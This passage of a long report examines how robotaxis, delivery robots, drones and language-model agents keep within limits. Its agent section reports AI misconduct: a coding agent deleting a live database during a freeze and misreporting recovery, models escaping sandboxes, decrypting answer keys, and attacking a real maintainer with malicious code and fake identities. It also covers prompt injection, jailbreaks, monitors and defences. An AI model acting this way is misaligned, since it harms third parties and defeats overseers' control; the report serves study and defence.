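Once Waymo's routing excludes freeways to comply with the DMV's order, the car no longer has to recognise a freeway closure or weigh it against a merging lorry, as it would under the software remedy. In the lorry example, p, C and H no longer matter because the car is never in the lane beside the cones. The order would work equally well if the true cause were something nobody has thought of yet.

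However, the order bars the cars from every open freeway lane as well as the closed ones, and it does nothing about construction on city streets. Some trips will move to slower roads with more pedestrians, and some passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. If Waymo's crash figures hold for freeways, the order could lead to more injuries overall, but it is hard to tell because the published figures don't separate freeways from other roads.

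Waymo had used the same tool itself in April and May, when it kept cars off freeways or limited their freeway use, and those restrictions presumably worked while they lasted. The important difference in November was who could end the restriction. Waymo imposed the May restriction and began lifting it 37 days later, when it judged the software ready. It also had a commercial reason to return to freeways, since it advertises freeway routes as a way to offer faster rides. Nothing in the record shows that this hurried the decision, but Waymo was both judging the risk and weighing the commercial benefit.

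Before its cars return, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News. That seems reasonable after two rounds of corrective measures and a third set of incidents. Construction workers are most at risk, and they have no say in how a robotaxi ranks hazards.

Collecting the evidence could take a while. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. It can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but if a specialist takes over early, Waymo can't observe what the car would have done. Simulation can supply many more cases, provided it includes the kinds of closure that the cars have failed to handle.

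The California DMV has no authority in other states. Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin voluntarily, so it can lift the restriction there itself, as it did in June.

### The flooded road

A flood recall from the same spring is a clearer example of a car detecting a danger and continuing. On April 20, an empty robotaxi came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

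Here the vehicle recognized the hazard, at least in part, but didn't respond adequately. The report doesn't explain why, but a planner that weighs risks against each other can easily settle on a compromise. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, while continuing at full speed risks the water, so slowing down may get the best score. Slowing down is sensible for many hazards, but it helps very little if the water is too deep to drive through.

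Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the conditions in which the cars could work, without changing this behaviour. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This is the same approach as taking cars off freeways, but the boundary is less definite than a freeway's because Waymo has to predict where water will collect.

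The prediction was apparently not good enough. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. That was about two weeks after Waymo filed the recall and a month after every affected car had received the interim remedy. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

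### Where things stand

Waymo filed its second freeway recall on November 19, 2026, for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The interim remedy is to keep them off freeways, and on November 30, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a permanent one. The DMV has given no date for deciding whether the cars can return.

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One plausible reading is that the car treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on November 6, before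 it filed the recall.

NHTSA is also looking into whether an older software fix worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report mentions that Waymo designed its system to avoid holding up priority vehicles. If that feature prompted the early starts, this would be another case of an aim overriding a limit, but the connection is a guess.

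Waymo updated the school bus software late in 2025. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations that led to the new inquiry came after the company said it had deployed the update. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles.

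## Delivery robots: city limits, company aims and the incident record

A delivery robot is much lighter than a robotaxi and moves at about a slow jogging pace, so it usually does less harm when it crosses a limit. But its permitted area is easy to widen, because much of it exists only in a permit and on the company's map.

### How a permitted area is made

The Florida statutes cited in Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026) let delivery robots use pavements and crosswalks. The robots have a pedestrian's rights and duties there, but must give way to people on foot. Under state law, cities can add safety rules but can't ban the robots or decide how many there are, the Miami Herald reported.

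A local permit can narrow the area further. In its form for testing robots, *Autonomous Delivery Device (ADD) on Sidewalks* (2025), San Francisco Public Works asks for the boundary streets and a map of each route with the width of every pavement. It also requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot, close enough to notice if it leaves the route.

Before launching in a new city, Coco Robotics makes its own map. Its fleet spends about a week recording pavements, kerb ramps and obstacles such as poles and narrow paths, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026).

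Remote staff decide some of what the robots do inside that map. In Chicago, a person watches each Coco robot, while its competitor Serve Robotics' robots mostly drive themselves and people step in when necessary, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026).

### Chicago's pilot

Grocery Dive reported that Chicago's scheme grew out of a trial on a university campus, and that in 2022 the city expected to re-examine the robots' boundaries as testing went on. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes a proposal to allow robots only on pavements and crosswalks, within geographic zones set by the permit rules. The business and transport departments manage those rules.

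The permits were to last two years and be non-renewable. Coco received its licence in November 2024, according to CBS News, so a two-year term would have ended in November 2026. But the programme as a whole will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Published accounts don't explain how the two dates fit together.

Coco started in Chicago's West Loop, River West and Fulton Market, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). By February 2026 it had added the Loop, South Loop and Greektown, and Serve covered 14 neighbourhoods, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). Each company had 50 robots.

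Both companies then tried to expand across the 1st Ward, a city council district. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents and refused the expansion. *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (La Spata, 2026) reports that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. People who dislike the robots may have been more likely to respond, so the figure could overstate opposition in the ward.

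The refusal did not affect Coco's existing area east of Wood Street, so Popular Science overstated it by calling it a temporary ban on operating in the ward. The two departments manage the permits, so La Spata's decision presumably holds because they and the companies accept it. Council members in the 44th and 46th wards had also surveyed residents, in November 2025.

### Who checks, and with what data

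Chicago's transport department told WBEZ that the two departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve. A monthly report can reveal a trend, but it comes too late to stop a robot that has left its zone, and the city depends on the company to record the crossing. The department's statement doesn't mention a live feed of the robots' positions.

Residents can complain through 311, the city's non-emergency service, which added a category for delivery robots in December 2025. But to report a boundary crossing, they would need to know where the boundary is. In March 2026 a Coco robot crashed in Old Town, which was not among the six neighbourhoods the Sun-Times had listed for Coco a month earlier. The list was probably incomplete, since the same article describes Coco robots in nearby Lincoln Park in 2025. Nobody has suggested that the robot was outside its zone, but a passer-by couldn't have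 used the list to tell whether it was.

The available incident counts differ widely. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that a petition to pause the pilot had collected more than 350 incident reports by December 8 of that year. The total reached about 850 by the following February.

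If "a handful" means five, the companies' figure is one incident every 6,000 miles, while 350 reports would be one every 86 miles. Neither total measures how often robots left their zones. The companies have an interest in a low count. The petition's form also collects complaints about blocked pavements, and several people may have reported the same event.

### Two bus shelters in three days

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town. Two days later a Coco robot broke another shelter at North Avenue and Larrabee Street. No injuries were reported in either crash, and the city held the companies responsible for the repairs.

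Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). "Failed" here seems to mean that the sensors missed the glass, which would make this a perception failure even if the hardware was working.

Several sensors give less protection when they share a weakness. If each of three sensors missed one obstacle in 100, and the misses were independent, all three would miss only one obstacle in a million. But sensors that rely on light can all miss clean glass. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which could help because sound doesn't pass through glass the way light does.

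Coco's crash also involved a human decision. Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations, said that dull light made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator chose to steer around a shelter post by going through the shelter. Coco then told its operators never to take that route, however clear it looks, and gave them more training.

Serve changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters. This can help even when the sensors miss the glass, because the shelters' locations are known. The published account doesn't give the new speed, but halving a robot's speed would cut its energy in a collision to a quarter.

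A slow zone also tolerates position error better than a keep-out zone. With an error of 3 metres, a keep-out zone around a shelter might close the whole pavement, while a slow zone can be large enough to allow for the error without blocking the route. A slow zone doesn't help with a glass shopfront that isn't on the map. Still, Serve's fix looks stronger than Coco's, which depends on each operator remembering an instruction.

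### Sorting the incidents

On August 31, 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a pavement. The video, which CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) placed in Lincoln Park, had gone viral by early September. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station.

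Every robot in the cluster may have been inside its zone and under its speed limit. A geofence that checks one robot at a time can't detect crowding, so the dispatch software would need a separate limit on how many robots can use the same stretch of pavement.

The main cases sort as follows, using the companies' explanations where they gave one:

| Cause | Cases | Did a robot leave its area? |
|---|---|---|
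| Perception | The two bus shelter crashes, one of which also involved an operator's decision | No report that either did |
| Hardware | The Coco robot that a train hit in Miami in January 2026 | No report that it did |
| Routing | The Lincoln Park cluster | No report that any did |
| Human interference | Three Serve robots flipped in December 2025, and probably a Coco robot recovered from a canal that July | The one in the canal |
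| Deliberate widening | Coco's larger Chicago area and the attempt to enter the rest of the 1st Ward | No, the companies sought a larger area |

Some cases don't fit the table because their causes are unclear. A Chicago man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, but later processed a claim for him. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and doesn't describe how the accident happened.

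No documented case shows a delivery robot leaving its zone because its own goal changed. The closest is a robot photographed among cars on South Miami Avenue, described in a caption in Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'* as "temporarily off the sidewalk and off course". The caption gives no cause, but a positioning error, a blocked sidewalk or a change in the planner's weights could explain it.

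### From the pavement to the street

The companies' aims have changed more visibly. In February 2026, Coco announced Coco 2, which can use streets and bike lanes "where legal and appropriate" at up to 13 mph. Earlier Coco robots had a top speed of about 5 mph. Coco says the new model operates fully autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers.

Speed has commercial value. In a given time, a robot travelling at 13 mph can go 2.6 times as far as one at 5 mph, so it can reach almost seven times the area if streets run evenly in every direction. Coco 2 also has up to six compartments, so one robot can serve several customers on a trip.

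The same increase in speed makes a collision more serious, because a robot at 13 mph has almost seven times the energy of one of equal weight at 5 mph. With the half-second delay and 1.5 m/s² braking used for the pavement robot in the geofence example, stopping distance grows from about 2.8 metres to about 14 metres. Coco 2 may brake harder, but stopping distance still rises steeply with speed.

Roads also carry different risks from pavements. On a pavement, the main danger is that the robot hits or obstructs a pedestrian. On a road, a car can hit the robot or a cyclist can swerve to avoid it, and a robot that stops after a fault may be standing in traffic. Coco's record of more than a million miles, mostly at pavement speeds, is therefore weak evidence about safety on roads.

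Chicago's permission covers pavements and crosswalks, so Coco would need new permission to use the city's roads. If the older robots' motors couldn't exceed 5 mph, replacing those robots with Coco 2 would also weaken the speed limit on pavements, because a physical limit would become a software setting that the company can change.

Coco argues that autonomous robots can serve more neighbourhoods and deliver late at night and in extreme weather, when couriers are scarce. It says its robots can cut delivery costs by up to 20% and create about one operations job for every ten robots, according to Axios' *Restaurant delivery robots return to D.C. with AI upgrade* (2026). Moving some robots into bike lanes could also relieve crowded pavements, but cyclists would have to share the lanes.

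Both companies argue that robots replace car trips. That would benefit pedestrians, since cars are far more dangerous to them, but only if the delivery would otherwise have been made by car and not by a bicycle courier. Chicago's transport department set out in 2022 to assess whether robots could replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing people on the pavement. In March 2026, petitioners were still asking the city to release its safety data.

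### Miami-Dade's proposed rules

Miami-Dade County tried to write limits for robots that were already on its pavements. The first draft dates from July 2026, and Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026) described a changed version before a final vote due on November 17:

| Rule | July draft | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on pavements | 10 mph | 8 mph |
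| Speed in crosswalks | 5 mph | 10 mph |
| Speed in busy pedestrian areas | 6 mph | 6 mph |
| Longest idle time on a pavement, unless delivering | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fines | $250, then $500 | $250 to $500 |

Both versions closed school zones to robots at certain hours. The higher crosswalk speed may have been meant to get robots out of the road sooner, since a 20-metre crossing takes about 9 seconds at 5 mph and half that at 10 mph. The new pavement speed and idle time match Miami Beach's rules, which Miami Today had reported in February.

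The July draft would have required geofencing technology that enforced speed limits automatically and let operators keep robots out of prohibited areas. It would also have required robots to stop if they lost contact with their operator, but not to stop in a prohibited area at a prohibited time. A robot that lost its signal inside a closed school zone would therefore have needed a way to leave on its own before stopping.

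Companies would have had 24 hours to report any incident that caused injury or property damage. They would not have had to report a robot that crossed a closed zone without causing either. The fines would also have been penalties in the earlier sense. If a forbidden shortcut saved a company $1 a trip, a $500 fine would outweigh the saving only if officials caught more than one trip in 500.

The county could not have copied the 1st Ward's refusal, because the county's draft allowed slow zones and restricted hours only if they didn't effectively prohibit robots from operating there.

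The rules passed the county's Transportation Committee in October, according to Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026). But enforcing them would have cost more than the fees would bring in, which the county code forbids. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported on December 2 that this had stopped the plan.

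## Changed instructions: language-model agents and the robots they steer

Software agents have a more troubling record than delivery robots. In several cases, a language model worked towards something its owner didn't want, or pursued a legitimate task in a way its owner had forbidden.

### Why the objective can change in mid-task

A conventional route planner stores the weight it gives to speed separately from its map, so a new street name can't change that weight. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the results of commands all as text, and generates its next action from all of them. Developers train models to give a user's words more authority than a sentence on a web page, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

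Checking a tool doesn't cover the text it loads. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but loads a file containing planted instructions. If the model follows them, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect such text before the model receives it, even though this adds delay.

A planted sentence can also persist across sessions if it gets into the notes that many agents reload at the start of each one. When several agents work together, one may give another's report more weight than a raw web page, although the report can repeat text from that page.

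An agent's objective can change for very different reasons. In prompt injection, an outsider plants the instruction. A user can also make a harmful request, deliberately or because someone has tricked them. An over-eager agent keeps its legitimate task but breaks a limit to finish it. This fits the term "change of motivation" only loosely, like the case of Waymo's closed lanes, because the task stays the same and the agent puts it ahead of the limit.

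A defence against one of these may do nothing about the others. Training a model to distrust commands on web pages doesn't help if the command comes from the user. It also doesn't help if the agent is over-eager, because then there is no suspicious command to notice.

### A request from a trusted user

Models have become fairly good at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them, the success rate rose to between 5% and 6%. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. Attempts also take little effort, and at a 0.1% success rate, a planted instruction that 10,000 agents read would still take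 over about ten of them.

The results were very different when the request came through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a request to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work, but one step had the agent collect cloud login credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. In 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

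All 25 runs used the same text, so the 96% measures how reliably that text worked, not how often such emails succeed. The researcher also had to deceive a person first. But the gap between 0.1% and 96% is far too large to attribute to one well-written email. The model's defences detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

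That is why only limits in the environment would have worked, such as an egress rule that blocks the outside address or a file boundary around the credentials, which apply no matter who made the request. Claude Code's default sandbox leaves most files readable, so protection would have depended mostly on the egress rule.

After the exercise, staff shared the working request in the company's chat system. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat, so the request could act as a planted instruction for any of them. The team added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

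### Over-eager agents

Anthropic has seen Claude models, without being asked, escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

One defence is a classifier, a separate model that judges each action before it takes effect. Claude Code's auto mode uses one in place of many of the user's approvals. It caught about 83% of over-eager actions in a test, but the test had only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. The classifier wrongly stopped about 0.4% of ordinary actions, few enough that users would probably leave it on.

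The classifier evaluates only the agent's actions, not its explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't change the result. But it still lets through about one in six over-eager actions, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a substitute for a sandbox.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin said the agent had instructions to change nothing without permission. The database held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback function restored it.

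Nobody had planted an instruction, and the agent did the opposite of what the user had asked. The agent later said it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty, but this is weak evidence of the cause because the same model generated the explanation.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which had a working connection to the live database, and nothing checked its commands against the freeze. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that development databases would be automatically separated from live ones, and that a new mode would let the agent plan without changing code. Separating the databases removes the agent's means of deleting live records. The planning mode is closer to a block, and gives users a way to enforce a freeze.

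### The July 2026 test

A more serious case came from a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the most the models could do.

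In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

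Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The activity began on July 25, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual traffic until July 28. The team then stopped every run within an hour.

The agents already had internet access, so none of them broke out of the sandbox. The limit they crossed existed only as the intended scope of the task, and no instruction specifically prohibited using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. The institute explains that it had not been clear such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

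An earlier warning came on July 21, when UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*).

In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had to choose between obeying the limit and completing the task. Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The mistake doesn't explain all the unsanctioned actions, since agents also took them in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

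Agents also affected one another through text. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, without any human attacker having to plant text.

UK AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Its October summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

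### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, to find out why the model attacked. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The original summary had misleadingly described real people as simulated, so the model was working partly from an earlier mistake.

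The researchers made that wording neutral, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and a simulator returned the result of every command so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the situation.

Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

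An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts that implied one, but a 12% failure rate is still far too high for a boundary. The prohibition might have worked better in the developer's or user's instructions, where people normally put such limits.

These results also help distinguish mistakes from changed goals. Mythos 5 attacked even though it had the correct information and its answers show that it could draw the right conclusion, so bad information is a poor explanation for much of its behaviour.

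Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause real harm, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument it gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the project, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In others, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the project was the intended solution.

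The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to test this.

Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on the model's own account. In separate incidents, Anthropic had told its model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The model therefore had much better grounds for its mistake than in the British test. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of these incidents because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This supports the auto mode classifier's policy of ignoring explanations.

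### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main explanation in its reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
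| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, given the last column, because a model that stops at practical obstacles might attack when they are easier to overcome. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. Even for Opus 5.5, zero attacks in 300 runs is compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 1%.

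Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, but these experiments can't separate their effects.

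GPT-6 Astra correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it might behave better on the real internet. Its attacks still violated its instructions.

Models' awareness of being tested is still rising. Anthropic reports that it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can tell how far to discount a good result.

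A model can also do well against one cause of changed behaviour and badly against another. Mythos 5, the most aggressive model in the British tests, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark at the time of the model's release. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries and did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Yet it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, which ran without production safeguards.

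The institute saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but Anthropic describes a related case from ordinary use. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into reversing the decision. This was much milder than inserting malicious code, but the target was again a real person who was blocking an agent's task.

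### Robots that take orders in words

A robot that uses a language model as its planner has the same problems. In 2024, Robey and colleagues used an automated attack called RoboPAIR to get three robot systems controlled by language models to accept harmful commands, often in every trial.

Much the same team then built RoboGuard, a defence that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). The owner writes general safety rules in ordinary language, and the robot keeps a map of the places and objects around it. A second language model, called the root of trust, uses this map to turn the rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. It writes them in temporal logic, the notation used for shields.

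The root-of-trust model receives the rules and the map but not the user's request, so a deceptive request can't influence it directly. An algorithm then compares the plan with the formal rules. If they conflict, it produces a plan that obeys the rules and stays as close as possible to the user's request.

Suppose a hospital robot has the rule "do not block emergency exits", and its map labels door 3 as an emergency exit. The root-of-trust model could write

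G ¬(parked at door 3)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A user asks the robot to wait at door 3 with a trolley, and the planner proposes going through the lobby and along the corridor to door 3, then parking. Only the last step breaks the rule, so the corrected plan might have the robot wait in the corridor. Whether the user described the request as a joke, a story or an emergency makes no difference, because the comparison uses only the plan and the rule.

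Under worst-case attacks, in simulations and on a real robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans. If the rate were 2.5%, an attacker who made 40 independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe plan carried out.

The remaining weakness is probably more in the translation than in the comparison. An algorithm can apply a formal rule exactly, but the language model may write the wrong rule, and the map may also be wrong. If the map labels the emergency exit only as "door", the root-of-trust model has no basis for a rule against parking there. Even correctly translated rules don't cover a hazard that the owner's general rules leave out.

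Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues addressed that last problem in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind. Their system generates rules in ordinary language from sources such as hospital injury reports, then amends them to handle exceptions. A model uses the resulting "constitution" to reject undesirable actions. The best version agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time on the team's benchmark, more often than rules written by people did.

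That figure can't be compared directly with RoboGuard's, because it measures judgement about what is desirable, not resistance to attack. Rules in ordinary language can cover situations that nobody has formalised, such as putting a hot pan within a toddler's reach. But a language model still has to decide whether each rule applies, so enforcement remains probabilistic. A robot could reasonably use both kinds of rule, with formal ones for the few things it must never do.

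Both methods check the robot's planned steps, but a permitted step can still be dangerous if the robot carries it out unsafely. "Take the trolley to reception" may pass either check whether the robot moves at walking pace or at full speed. The robot therefore also needs a filter on its speed and distance from people. Like the delivery robot's barrier, this filter does not depend on language.

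## Limits that people can lift: drone pilots, drivers and approval prompts

Many limits depend on the person they are supposed to restrain. A drone pilot who wants to film a wildfire may only have to dismiss a warning, and a programmer tired of an agent's approval prompts can accept them all. In both cases, the limit fails even if the software works perfectly.

### DJI's no-fly zones become warnings

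DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, introduced its geofence voluntarily in 2013. It added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crash-landed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). By 2018 there were four grades of zone, which Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, describe:

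| Zone | What the pilot had to do to fly there |
|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing, though the app showed a message |
| Enhanced warning | Override the restriction in the app |
| Authorisation | Unlock the zone with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | Ask DJI to unlock it |

A drone could not take off inside a restricted zone, according to Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*. If it reached the border from outside, it slowed down and hovered, and if it got inside, it landed automatically.

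On January 13, 2025, DJI began using a software update to turn its restricted zones in the United States, which had blocked flights, into enhanced warning zones, where pilots get an alert and can carry on (DJI, 2025). It had started making this change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier. In November 2025, DJI extended the change to the rest of the world and announced that it would close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

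DJI defended the change mainly by arguing that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, pointed out that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace either (DroneXL, 2025). DJI also argued that the authorities can now enforce the rules themselves through Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, like a number plate on a car. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it has no such requirement.

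DJI's limits also drew practical complaints. A pilot could get instant permission from LAANC, the FAA's automated approval system, to fly near an airport, and then have to wait for DJI's staff to review a separate application. Welsh said about half of America's urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could require both approvals. DJI's airport zones followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's maps.

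These are decent reasons. DJI also claimed that the geofence had always been a tool for education, not enforcement, but that is much harder to accept because the geofence stopped drones from taking off.

Welsh also said that the geofence was "never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong". That is probably true, but plenty of pilots who enter closed airspace are careless or don't know the rules, and a block works well on them. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change. He wrote that substantial evidence showed geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and that the change could have an enormous impact among pilots who know less about airspace restrictions.

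Remote ID is also a weaker replacement than it sounds, because pilots can switch it off on drones that weigh less than 250 grams. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, October 2026) reports DJI's warning about a pirated copy of its flight app. The copy lets drones take off in no-fly zones and turns off the identification signal.

Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that some people suspected a political motive, because the US change came ten days after a Commerce Department notice that could lead to a ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied this, and the earlier European rollout supports the denial.

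The best evidence comparing the grades of zone comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues put a receiver for DJI's radio signals on a roof for 19 days in early 2018. It recorded 258 usable detections of 77 drones. None of the detections was in a restricted zone and two were in authorisation zones, but 129 were in enhanced warning zones and 227 in at least one ordinary warning zone. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing protects an area only if it restricts the flight in some way.

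The counts are not adjusted for how much of the city each kind of zone covered, or for how many people wanted to fly there. Few hobbyists have reason to fly over a runway, but a wide ring around an airport may contain thousands of back gardens. Still, it is not encouraging that half the detections were in the grade of zone that DJI later chose for its former no-fly areas.

### The collision over Los Angeles

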